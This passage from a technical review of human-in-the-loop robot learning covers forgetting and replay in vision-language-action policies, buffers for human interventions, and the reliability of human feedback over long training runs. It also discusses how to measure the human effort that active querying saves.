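They then collected new demonstrations for five tasks on which it did poorly. INSIGHT, the help predictor described earlier, picked the first uncertain state in each attempt. The researchers reset the simulator to that state and recorded an expert completing the task from there. For comparison, they collected the same number of demonstrations for these tasks from the normal starting positions, a method they call passive collection.

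| Further training | All ten tasks | Five targeted tasks | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| Passive demonstrations + all old data | 60.2% | 33.2% | 87.2% |
| Active demonstrations + all old data | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |
| Active + old data from the ten tasks | 68.6% | 47.2% | 90.0% |
| Active + old data from the targeted tasks | 63.2% | 42.8% | 83.6% |
| Active demonstrations only | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
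| Active only, low learning rate | 62.8% | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| Active only, elastic weight consolidation | 61.4% | 32.0% | 90.8% |

With all the old data mixed in, the active demonstrations raised success by 12.6 percentage points, while the passive ones made almost no difference. Success was 72.4% with demonstrations from only the first uncertain state in each attempt, and 68.4% with demonstrations from every uncertain state. That difference could be chance, but the extra demonstrations clearly brought no large benefit.

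After training on the active demonstrations alone, the policy failed nearly every attempt at the five tasks they covered, probably because the demonstrations began partway through each task, at the uncertain state, and the policy forgot how to get that far. It also lost much of its skill at the other five tasks, and it got worse as training continued.

Karli and Fitzgerald tried two ways of protecting old skills without old data in the training batches. One was to take much smaller steps, with a learning rate a thousandth of the usual peak. The other was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017 that penalizes changes to important weights:

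L_EWC(θ) = L_CE(θ) + λ Σ_j F_j (θ_j − θ₀,j)²

L_CE is the ordinary training loss on the new data, θ_j is the current value of weight j, and θ₀,j is its value before training. F_j estimates how strongly the network's predictions on old data depend on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. EWC needs old data to calculate F_j, but not to train on afterwards.

In the two-weight example, the score on the open stretch depends only on w₁, so F₁ is positive and F₂ is zero. The penalty holds w₁ at 1 and leaves w₂ free to fall to −2, which is the right solution. In a large network, far more weights affect both old and new behaviour, so a penalty strong enough to prevent forgetting also blocks new learning.

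Both methods kept the old skills but learned little. With EWC, success on the targeted tasks was exactly the same as before training. The EWC runs also used the low learning rate, so they don't isolate the penalty's effect. The low learning rate alone did best after only 100 training steps, when the policy can hardly have changed. Its success rate was then 62.8%, and the difference from the original 59.8% could be due to chance.

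Replay worked better, but the results depended on which old data the program replayed. Replaying old data from the ten tasks worked nearly as well as replaying the full collection, and the difference could be due to chance. When the program replayed only data from the targeted tasks, success on the other five was 83.6%, significantly below the 90.0% with data from all ten. Adding EWC did not reliably make up for the missing data. Similarly, replaying old answers about the obstacle won't keep the arm from forgetting the approach.

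The evidence for active collection is weaker than the table suggests, because its advantage depends on a preprocessing choice. Before training, the program rescales the numbers that describe the robot's state and actions, using statistics from a dataset. In the main comparison, the researchers recalculated these statistics for each combined set of old and new data, and active collection led passive collection by 12 points. When they used the same demonstrations but kept the original statistics, active collection reached 61.6% and passive collection 60.6%, which is no significant difference. Karli and Fitzgerald suggest that the old statistics keep the policy close to its previous behaviour and limit what it can learn.

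This also affects the comparison with new data alone, because that run used the old statistics and the 72.4% run used new ones. It is fairer to compare the 28.4% from new data alone with the 61.6% that replay reached using the old statistics. That gap still clearly shows forgetting.

The researchers also picked the best checkpoint of each training run using the same evaluation scores they reported. If ten checkpoints were equally good, the highest score among them would typically be about three points too high by chance. This inflates the score of every trained policy relative to the untrained one, though it can't easily explain a 12-point gap between two trained policies. The significance tests account for chance in the 500 attempts but not for differences between training runs. The researchers worked only in simulation, where they could return to any uncertain state, and they tested only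 one round of collection, while a robot that queries throughout its training would go through many.

### Ten tasks on real arms

Zhu and colleagues studied forgetting on physical robots, without active querying. They trained π0.5, a VLA with about 2.7 billion weights, on five one-arm tasks, such as hanging a cup and folding a towel, and five two-arm tasks, such as folding a T-shirt. The policy learned the tasks in each group one after another, from 500 demonstrations per one-arm task and 300 per two-arm task. Scores run from 0 to 100, with credit for completed steps.

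| | One-arm tasks | Two-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| One policy, all tasks at once | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One task after another, new data only | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One task after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

After learning the fifth one-arm task without replay, the policy scored 20 on the first task and 0 on the second. With replay, it kept the earlier tasks and often learned new ones better than a separate policy did. Replay also beat training on all tasks at once for the same number of steps, but in the one-arm group that advantage came mainly from one task, button pressing, on which the jointly trained policy scored only 33. All runs used the same random seed, so the study doesn't show how much these scores vary between runs.

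A very small buffer was enough to keep earlier learning. Zhu and colleagues kept 20% of one task's demonstrations in their main experiments, and also tried 2% and 0.2%. From the time the policy first learned a task to the end of training, its score on that task changed by an average of +1.5 with the 20% buffer, +0.3 with the 2% buffer and −9.0 with the 0.2% buffer. The 2% buffer had room for ten demonstrations, which under the published algorithm is two per task by the time the fifth task begins.

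How often the program used the buffer mattered more. When 5% of training batches came from it, scores on old tasks fell by 21 points on average. At 10% they fell by about 9, and at 20% they rose by 1.5. At 50% they rose by 8.7, but the policy learned new tasks less well. Such gains can be misleading, because a policy that learns a task poorly at first has more room to improve later.

The setting that worked in each group failed when one-arm and two-arm tasks alternated. In every one-arm example the other arm stayed still, so training on those examples taught the policy to suppress that arm's movements, and skill at the two-arm tasks declined. Zhu and colleagues raised the replay share to 30% and drew two-arm demonstrations twice as often as one-arm ones. With these changes, the average loss after all ten tasks was 2.7 points. An arm that queries only near an obstacle has a similar problem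 if every new example there is labeled "up", because training can then weaken the other five moves everywhere.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how to rescale the actions, and keeping the first task's statistics throughout worked best. Learning suffered when each task had its own scale. Karli and Fitzgerald's result is compatible with this, even though they recalculated the statistics. They did so once for all the data, so old and new actions still shared a scale. A buffer should therefore store the original measurements, so that the program can convert everything again if the scale changes.

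### Do large pretrained models forget less?

Some researchers think that large pretrained policies are naturally resistant to forgetting. Zhu and colleagues describe earlier simulation studies in which VLAs retained old skills with very small replay buffers. In one of these studies, a VLA trained on tasks in sequence retained them without replay when only a small part of the model was adapted, using reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

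Zhu and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real robots. The simulated tasks resemble one another, and some may have been in the models' pretraining data, in which case the models would be recalling them instead of retaining something new. Some of the studies also calculated the rescaling statistics from the whole sequence of tasks, including those the robot had not yet reached.

The severe losses on real arms support this doubt, and Karli and Fitzgerald found severe forgetting even in simulation. But neither study compared a pretrained model with a smaller one trained from scratch, so a pretrained model might still forget less. Ten stored demonstrations were enough, which also fits the more modest claim that such models need little replay, but designers should still include it.

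### Separate buffers for human and robot data

A robot that practises by itself soon has far more of its own data than human data. HIL-SERL, the system Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, deals with this by using two buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot's own steps go into a second buffer, and human interventions go into both. Each training batch takes half its data from each buffer. If the demonstration buffer held 2,500 steps and the second buffer held 25,000, training would sample a typical human step about ten times as often as one of the robot's own.

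The policies reached 100% success on every task, including inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Imitation learning with the same amount of human data averaged 49.7%. These results are strong evidence for the whole system, but not for the even split alone. Luo and colleagues also warn against long interventions that repeatedly carry the robot to success, because they make the program overestimate how good the robot's situation is early in training.

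Newer systems avoid some forgetting by freezing the large model. In *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), the VLA first adapts to the task from demonstrations and then stays frozen, so further practice can't damage it. A small network learns to improve the VLA's proposed actions by choosing actions that have a high estimated value and stay close to the proposal. This network controls only the hardest part of the task, such as the final alignment of a screw. On a difficult screw-driving task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%.

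RL Token uses a single buffer for the VLA's attempts, the small network's attempts and human interventions. When a person intervenes, the program stores their action in place of the VLA's proposal. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, object that in states where the VLA goes wrong, the small network therefore starts from a good human action during training but from the VLA's bad proposal in use.

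BEE stores both the proposal and the correction. It also copies each correction into a second buffer and takes half of every batch from there, as HIL-SERL does. A separate model learns from the pairs of proposals and corrections how a person would change a proposal, and how consistently they would change each joint's movement. The policy must stay close to the predicted correction for joints that people correct consistently, and has more freedom for the others. In a test on plugging in a phone charger, the spread of people's corrections varied about threefold between joints.

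Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods with the same amount of robot data. The intervention rate is the share of training steps under human control.

| | Original VLA, success | RL Token, success | BEE, success | RL Token, interventions | BEE, interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% | 23% | 12% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% | 62% | 17% |
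| Align a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% | 85% | 65% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% | 26% | 27% |

RL Token lowered performance on the charger task at this budget and needed about three times the data to reach 97%. These figures come from the paper on the competing method, and the two systems differ in more than their buffers. But one of BEE's own tests supports storing the proposal. When the correction model did not receive it, performance on the packet task was worse than with no correction model. Storing an extra action takes almost no space, and the proposal is otherwise lost once the policy changes.

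### Keeping flawed interventions without copying them

The even split gives human data extra weight, which helps only if the data are good. Interventions on humanoid robots are often poor. In the *ROVE* (2026) experiments, an operator in a virtual-reality headset took over a robot's whole body, including its hands, when it was about to fail. Even skilled operators hesitated, pulled the hand back or needed time to adjust to the robot's pose.

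ROVE divides each intervention into an adaptation stage, when the operator is still getting control, and a recovery stage, when the task makes progress. It subtracts 1 point for each step, 500 for a failed attempt, and 500 at the end of the adaptation stage. If the recovery then takes 100 steps, its first state has a value of about −100, while the states just before it have values of about −600. The program therefore treats what led to the takeover as nearly as bad as a failure, and the recovery as worth learning from.

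The buffer mixes good and bad attempts, so ordinary averaging would undervalue states from which a good recovery is possible. ROVE instead trains its value estimate with a loss that weights errors by τ when the recorded outcome is better than the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is worse. If two recordings from the same state ended with −100 and −500, their average would be −300, but with τ = 0.9 the estimate settles at −140. ROVE then labels the 30% of actions that most improve on this value as positive and the rest as negative. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels, and ROVE steers it towards positive actions when the robot is working, so bad actions can stay in the buffer without becoming examples to imitate.

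Over three rounds of practice and intervention, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied every intervention from the same kind of data, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on the original demonstrations. ROVE also did better on average than a version that used its value estimates to discard weak segments and copied the rest. These results are based on 20 whiteboard attempts and 30 toaster attempts per policy.

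The method depends on marking the end of the adaptation stage correctly. When the researchers moved the penalty to the moment of takeover, success on the whiteboard task dropped from 80% to 50%. That run also used a longer look-ahead to estimate values, which alone had reduced success to 65%. The misplaced penalty therefore accounts for only 15 points, a difference that could be chance with 20 attempts per policy. When in doubt, the researchers recommend placing the boundary too late rather than too early, because a late boundary loses a few good actions, while an early one teaches the program that the operator's fumbling is part of a successful recovery.

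## Keeping human supervision reliable over a long run

A program that replays stored answers treats an answer from the first minute and one from the fiftieth as the same kind of evidence. But the person giving them may tire, comment less often, or expect more as the robot improves, and someone else may take over halfway through training. These changes can look alike in the data but call for different remedies.

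### Fatigue, measured and assumed

Papers often name fatigue as a cause without testing for it. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) suggests that fatigue may change how much feedback people give and how correct it is, and that a feedback budget might help, but it measures neither effect. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) includes mood and fatigue in a program that chooses who labels each example. It assumes that accuracy rises by 6% for each point of mood on a ten-point scale, a cautious reduction from an earlier estimate of 12%.

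Some of the clearest measurements come from text labelling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, a possible sign that they had begun to repeat labels without thinking. For two of the three, runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch, when agreement was falling fastest.

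The length of runs of identical labels is a poor test of fatigue in a person training a robot, because it also depends on the mix of labels. If half the robot's moves are good, in random order, a fully attentive person produces runs that average 2 labels. If 90% are good, the average is 5.6, so longer runs may just mean that the robot has improved.

Other studies found no decline, or found that people got better. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024) compared how well people taught robots in the first and second halves of an experiment. Their average success rate fell by only 0.6%, although individuals varied. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) followed six people who controlled robots remotely. Over five to seven weeks, their output rose from about 180–400 successful items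 per hour to 790–1,030. The team also reports that operators felt discomfort after about 62 minutes at a screen but only 19 minutes in virtual reality. These times are useful for planning breaks, but they measure discomfort rather than mistakes.

Fatigue probably does make people less accurate in long, repetitive sessions. But none of these studies followed people who rated a robot's moves for hours, so there is no good estimate of how fast their accuracy falls.

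### Why people comment less

MacGlashan and colleagues note that in several earlier studies, trainers gave less feedback as training went on. Fatigue is one explanation. Another is that trainers have less to say, as we should expect if people judge an action against the robot's usual behaviour.

Suppose that near the obstacle the arm can step only up, which is worth 6, or straight ahead, which is worth 1. If it goes up 10% of the time, the average value is 1.5, and a step up has an advantage of 4.5 over that average. At 50% the advantage is 2.5, and at 90% it is only 0.5, so the person praises the step less as the arm learns it.

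A decline in teaching effort is similarly ambiguous. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), the share of participants who went on to teach more fell from 54% to 29% over five rounds of positive feedback in one group, and from 47% to 27% in another. Those who stopped may have been tired, or they may have decided that the robot had learned enough.

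Giving less praise over time can undo correct behavior if the program treats the amount of praise as a measure of how good an action is. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, with many rapid presses that added up to a large reward. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this with a single press, it drove forward. The single press was a much smaller reward than the earlier total, so it lowered the predicted reward for staying still below that for driving forward.

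A program that records only "good" or "bad" avoids this fault. But if it requires an answer when a move is about as good as usual, neither label fits well and the person's choice may be close to arbitrary. An "as expected" button would let the person answer honestly.

### Praise that goes out of date

The evidence that people raise their standards as the robot improves is stronger than the evidence for fatigue. In MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual-dog experiment, people on average praised a mediocre step only if they had seen the dog behave badly earlier. Those who had seen it behave well gave the step an average of −10.8 on the scale from −50 to 50. The researchers had told each group in advance how well trained its dog was, so some of the difference may come from that description.

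Early in training, the arm drives straight into the obstacle. Then it starts stepping sideways and gets around by a long, clumsy route, and the person approves the sideways step eight times. Later the arm learns to rise smoothly over the obstacle. It still steps sideways occasionally, and the person has pressed "bad" for this three times so far.

The feedback buffer now holds eight "good" and three "bad" answers about the same step. A network that weights them all equally predicts "good" with probability 8/11, or 0.73. A filter that keeps only answers that match the model's prediction will keep the old "good" answers and reject the new "bad" ones. A gate based on the number of answers won't trigger another query, because the step already has eleven.

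Correcting for a fixed noise rate doesn't help either, because the person was right both times. They first judged the behaviour better than what the robot had done before, and later judged it worse than what the robot could do by then. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to any training signal that depends on the learner's current competence, and describes such signals as closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

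The program can limit the problem by storing the date and policy version with each answer. It can also show the person recordings of the sideways and upward routes together and ask which is better, so the answer doesn't depend on what the robot usually does.

### How the robot's ability changes corrections

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the EEG system, used a real robot arm to measure how a robot's competence affects people's corrections. Sixty people each watched the arm place 64 coloured shapes into matching holes and pushed it towards the right hole when they thought it necessary. The arm was set to succeed in 25% of placements for half of the participants and 75% for the other half.

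| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust a competent robot and let its mistakes pass. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

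The overall error rate hardly differs between the two robots. The incompetent robot had 48 failures and 16 successes, and people made about 5.7 wrong decisions, or 9%. The competent robot had 16 failures and 48 successes, and people made about 5.2 wrong decisions, or 8%. But most errors with the incompetent robot were failures that people let pass, while most with the competent one were needless corrections. A program that tracks a single noise rate would miss this change.

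It also affects how a program should interpret silence. The paper advises relying less on silence when the robot is competent. It reports that 7.1% of the placements people left alone were going to fail with the competent robot, compared with 4.1% with the incompetent one. These figures are hard to reconcile with the error rates in the table, which imply about 1% for the competent robot and about a quarter for the incompetent one. The advice therefore needs checking before anyone builds it into a program.

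The experiment also varied how the arm moved. Predictable motion takes a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerates the direction of travel so that an observer can guess the goal early, and illegible motion hides the goal. With legible motion, people corrected the competent robot after 13.6 seconds on average and the incompetent one after 14.8, and predictable motion gave a similar difference. Legibility did not significantly affect how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary, but the study could have missed a modest effect because it had only ten people in each combination of conditions.

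People missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, the opposite of what fatigue would cause. They may have needed time to learn what the robot could do. But each person saw only one level of competence, and the robot only appeared to learn. The study therefore compares reactions to two robots and doesn't show how one person's standards change as a robot improves.

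### When someone else takes over

A change of teacher can suddenly change the standard used to judge the robot. Asking how much of the task is complete can reduce this effect, because people mostly agree on what "not started" and "finished" mean, but less on what counts as "quite good". In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate what percentage of a task a robot had completed, and compared these estimates with ordinary ratings from 0 to 100.

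Two groups of 18 people watched a robot make tea in five recorded attempts. Progress estimates varied less between people than ratings did in all four flawed attempts, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. When the robot dropped the cup at the start of one attempt, the standard deviation was 15.6 points for progress and 28.3 for ratings. By the end of that attempt, people on average put progress at 23% but still gave a rating of 91, apparently because the later movements looked fine. A separate test found no significant difference in workload or time between the two kinds of feedback.

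Progress estimates leave out how well the robot did the work. When it dropped the cup onto the table but still made the tea, people estimated progress at 89% but gave an average rating of 63. The method would therefore be better for teaching a robot to reach a goal than to handle things gently. Fixed endpoints might also keep one person's standards from rising over time, but Yu and colleagues compared different people and did not retest the same people weeks later.

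### Prompts that miss the moment

A robot that gets feedback only when it asks may never learn what bothered the person between questions. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). In a virtual workshop, 44 people sorted objects while a humanoid robot carried crates to and from them. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to indicate whether the robot kept enough distance from people and other robots.

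One group saw a form with a question at every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other group could open the same form whenever they wanted. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes.

| | Prompted | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Positive responses | 93% | 78% |

The extra questions made no credible difference to workload, although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. But unprompted responses were clearly a better match than prompted ones for the sense of safety people reported in a questionnaire afterwards. The averages also imply that people gave more negative responses without prompts (about 1.2 each, compared with 0.6 with prompts), even though they answered fewer questions.

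The prompts came at fixed intervals, regardless of the robot's uncertainty, so the experiment did not test active querying. A gate that asked just after the robot had passed too close might have done much better. Coroiu and colleagues also note that each prompt coincided with the completion of a task, which may have encouraged approval. The robot always stopped before a collision, so its distance was in a sense always "sufficient". The robot did not learn from the answers, so it is unknown which group would have trained it better.

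Relying on people to speak up is also risky because some may never do so. Four more people completed the experiment without giving any feedback, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

### Questions and the person's other work

People also find it hard to decide when to check on a robot. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) gave 12 people two jobs, copying words by hand and teaching a robot arm to sort cups. In all versions of the method, the robot tries unfamiliar moves while someone is watching and otherwise prefers moves the person has approved. In the active version, it also calls the person over, but only if it has no approved move for the current state and a minimum time has passed since its last request.

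| | Person decides when to watch | Robot asks at fixed intervals | Robot asks when unsure, after a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves judged | 5.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Words copied | 77 | 120 | 136 |
| Annoyance, from 1 to 4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Compared with leaving the choice to the person, the active version cut feedback by 49% and let people copy 78% more words. Most of the gain in words copied came from telling people when to watch, because fixed intervals alone raised the word count by 57%. Asking only when unsure raised it by a further 13%. The differences in annoyance were not significant, and neither were those in learning, which is unsurprising after 12 moves per version.

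The robot stops asking about a state once any move there has more approvals than rejections. This is risky over a long run because one mistaken or outdated "good" can permanently end the questions about that state.

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) studied how people experience a robot's questions. Twenty-four people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to recognize patterns made of paper shapes, such as a house made of a pink triangle on a square. Simon asked nothing in the first session. In the other three, it asked after every example, only under certain conditions, or only when the person invited questions.

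People enjoyed every version with questions more than the silent one, and Simon learned better when it asked questions. The silent session always came first, so practice may explain part of the difference. Only 6 of the 24 people taught the silent robot its pattern exactly. When Simon asked after every example, some people found teaching very easy, but others felt bombarded. People also reported less control in this version than in any other. Of the last two versions, two thirds preferred the one where they invited the questions, while the rest liked having the robot take the initiative.

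People also declined to answer for reasons other than annoyance. Simon could ask to change only one of the two shapes at a time, so it sometimes asked a question whose answer it could already predict. Such questions made up most of those people declined when Simon asked under certain conditions. Cakmak and colleagues warn that such questions may also make people less willing to answer useful ones.

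### Checks and their price

These checks are within reach of most projects. The costs assume a budget of 300 good-or-bad answers.

| Check | Cost |
|---|---|
| Repeat old questions | 20 queries, whose answers can still train the robot |
| Insert questions with known answers | 20 queries, which teach the robot little |
| Track agreement by session | 30 queries, if one in ten comes at a random time |
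| Give recent answers more weight | No queries, but the 300 answers count for about 224 |
| Schedule breaks | No queries, but five minutes is enough for about 75 comparisons |
| Let the person comment unprompted | No scheduled queries, but about five responses per quarter of an hour at the DLR rate |

Repeated questions should use recordings, because a real arm can rarely return to exactly the same state. Even a steady teacher who is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, will repeat their earlier answer only 58% of the time. The direction of the changes is better evidence of a shift in standards. Suppose the program repeats ten questions that first got "good" and ten that got "bad". Random errors should reverse about as many in each group. If six answers change and all six go from "good" to "bad", the person's standards have probably risen, since random errors would all go that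 way less than 2% of the time. A new teacher can answer the same 20 questions, which shows where the two people differ before their answers mix in the buffer.

Questions with known answers are better at detecting inattention. They might show the arm about to hit the obstacle or moving freely towards the goal, in equal numbers, so that someone who always presses "good" scores 50%. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the expected score on 20 questions goes from 18 to 14, a large enough drop to notice. But reliably detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 350 questions per session, which is more than the whole budget. With a teacher that noisy, such as an EEG classifier, a new calibration session makes more sense.

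Agreement can mean agreement with the model or with a second person. Either way, the program should calculate it from randomly timed questions, as it does when checking calibration. Raw agreement also rises as the robot improves. If two people each press "good" 90% of the time without looking, they agree on 82% of moves. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

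An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17. A falling kappa shows that something has changed, but not whether the cause is fatigue, rising standards or model errors. The conformal gates described earlier can respond to such a change without identifying its cause.

Recent answers deserve more weight if standards have risen. If an answer loses half its weight with every 100 that follow, 300 answers give estimates about as precise as 224 equally weighted ones would. But the oldest answers keep only an eighth of their original weight, and they may be the only ones about the easy approach at the start of the task. Reducing an answer's weight only when there are newer answers about similar moves is safer, because it discounts outdated praise without making the program forget how the task begins.

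The supervisor should take breaks before feeling discomfort, perhaps after 15 minutes in a VR headset or 45 minutes at a screen. The robot can practise during breaks if it is safe without supervision. To test directly whether the person was tired, the program can compare their accuracy on the last questions before a break with their accuracy on the first questions after it.

The button for unprompted comments should work at any time, even when the robot is confident. The program should store these comments separately from answers to its questions. People tend to speak up at unusual moments, so an estimate of the robot's success rate based on their comments could be very inaccurate.

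## Testing whether the questions saved human effort

Checking the person's answers takes some of the time that active querying should save. To show a net saving, researchers have to compare the full system with simpler ones that received the same amount of human help.

### Comparisons to look for

The most important comparison is with a robot that has the same query budget but asks at random moments. Wang and colleagues' 2020 tests lacked this comparison. Asking at evenly spaced intervals is a good second baseline because it needs no uncertainty estimate. Neither baseline is easy to beat, since random selection has done as well as active selection in several studies of preference comparisons.

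Two methods can make the same number of queries but take different amounts of human time. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) matched methods on human time instead, in simulations of 100 robots that shared 10 supervisors. They set the random baseline to receive, on average, as much help as their own method. Another baseline got no corrections during training but started with extra demonstrations that took the same amount of human time.

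Hoque and colleagues included that last control in their simulated peg-insertion test of ThriftyDAgger. They trained a policy only on demonstrations, with about as much extra human data as the querying methods collected. It succeeded in 24 of 100 attempts, as did SafeDAgger, an older method that asks for help when it predicts that its action will differ from the supervisor's. SafeDAgger's questions apparently helped no more than extra demonstrations did. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts.

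These figures are for robots working without help. With a supervisor on call, SafeDAgger succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts and ThriftyDAgger in all 20. Researchers who publish a success rate should therefore state whether anyone was helping the robot.

Researchers also need to remove each protection in turn, and then remove them together. Suppose the full system succeeds in 80% of attempts, 78% without its noise filter and 77% without replay. If success falls to 50% with both removed, either part can largely make up for the loss of the other, so removing them one at a time understates their importance. To test a purified buffer's filter separately, researchers can replace the buffer with an equally large random sample of old answers, so that the system still replays old answers but doesn't filter them. Every version should get the same amount of tuning, and the answers used for tuning count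 as human effort.

Finally, researchers have to retest old skills after the robot has trained on new ones. They can save one set of starting positions on the open stretch and another near the obstacle, then test the arm from both sets after every round of training. If success from the open stretch falls from 95% to 70% while success near the obstacle rises from 20% to 60%, the average rises from 57.5% to 65% and hides the forgetting. The robots should get no help or further training during these tests.

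### Counting minutes instead of labels

Labeling can be a small part of the human effort. In a real-robot test in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person made only 5 comparisons for lifting a banana and 10 for opening a drawer. But the researchers also recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by steering the arm from a keyboard.

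Counting interruptions can also change which method appears to save more effort. Suppose each answer takes 4 seconds, and each interruption adds 15 seconds for turning to the robot and back. A method that asks 300 questions in 10 batches takes 22.5 minutes of the person's time. One that asks 150 questions separately takes 47.5 minutes, although it uses half as many labels.

A useful log records when each request arrived, when the person responded and when they returned to their own work. It also includes calibration, demonstrations, resets and time spent standing by. *LazyDAgger* (2021) proposed counting switches between robot and human control as a measure of burden, but the length of each intervention matters too. In the peg-insertion test, the averages per successful training episode were:

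| | SafeDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 3.89 | 0.88 |
| Human actions | 19.8 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often but required more than twice as many actions from them. By the earlier burden formula, it saves effort only if each switch takes as much time as about eight actions. These averages leave out failed episodes, which also take the person's time, so a full account requires the totals for the whole training run.

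Someone who must stand by during training is not free to do other work, even if they rarely intervene. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, the new method cut average training time on five real-robot tasks from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. If a person has to be present throughout, this saves them an average of 17.7 minutes per task.

*Fleet-DAgger* combines performance and effort in one number, the return on human effort:

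(supervisors / robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

The new method scored up to 8.8 times higher than the baselines in simulation, where trained programs acted as supervisors. With four real robot arms and two human supervisors, it led by only a small margin. The researchers suggest that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, and that this makes the robot uncertain even when it needs no help.

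The ratio can also favour a poor robot that never asks. With one robot and one supervisor, a robot with 10 successes and no human time scores 10, while a robot with 90 successes and 20 units of human time scores only 4.3. Researchers should therefore also report success and human time separately, preferably as a curve showing how much human time each method needs to reach a given success rate.

The work can be tiring in ways that minutes do not capture. The usual measure of this workload is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about mental demand, effort, frustration and other demands. Performance on a second task, such as the card-matching game in the ThriftyDAgger study, shows how much attention the robot takes from other work. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies in which people trained robots through feedback. Eight of the studies counted the answers people gave, but only five measured mental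 workload.

### A saving of 545 queries

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) reports one of the largest savings. Its method is for assistive robots, such as exoskeletons, that must learn what each user wants. The user tries a new control setting and compares it with the previous one. The program learns how settings affect the user and which effects the user prefers. It then chooses the next setting to reduce its uncertainty about close preferences.

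They tested it on 30 simulated users and counted the queries needed to predict preferences with 10% error.

| Questions chosen by | Queries needed | Time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 958 | 1,916 min |
| Mutual information | 563 | 1,126 min |
| New method | 413 | 826 min |

The new method needed 545 fewer queries than random selection, which Park and Collins equate to 1,090 minutes of experiments. They simulated the users and assumed two minutes per query, so they did not measure any real person's time. Ordinary mutual information alone saved 395 of the 545 queries. At two minutes per query, even the best method would take a real user almost 14 hours.

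The number of queries needed also depends on how fine a distinction the robot must learn. On pairs whose true scores differed by at least 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new method reached 10% error after about 50 queries. Mutual information had a less dependable advantage. It needed more queries than random selection when users cared about the largest number of outcomes tested.

Noise raised the number of queries needed but increased the relative benefit of active querying. This result depends on how the simulated users made mistakes. They misjudged each option's score slightly, so they chose the worse option 24% of the time when the true scores differed by 0.02, but only 0.23% of the time when they differed by 0.08. The simulator never flipped answers at random, and the selection score used the simulator's actual noise level, so active querying could take into account which questions were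 most likely to produce errors. If a person is wrong 30% of the time on every question, choosing different questions can't reduce the error rate, so the finding may not extend to distracted people or EEG classifiers.

### What simulated teachers leave out

Many simulated teachers follow a design from 2021. *B-Pref* starts with a perfect teacher, who always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and adds one fault at a time:

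- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The short-sighted teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one, so a step 20 steps before the end counts only 12% as much as the last.
- The skipping teacher declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward.
- The undecided teacher calls it a tie if the two rewards are close.

Another teacher chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The benchmark divides the total reward of each policy learned from preferences by that of a policy trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two earned the same reward. On a four-legged walking task, choosing questions by uncertainty beat random selection, even though the undecided teacher answered more of those questions with a tie. Changing the number of questions early or late in training made little difference on most tasks.

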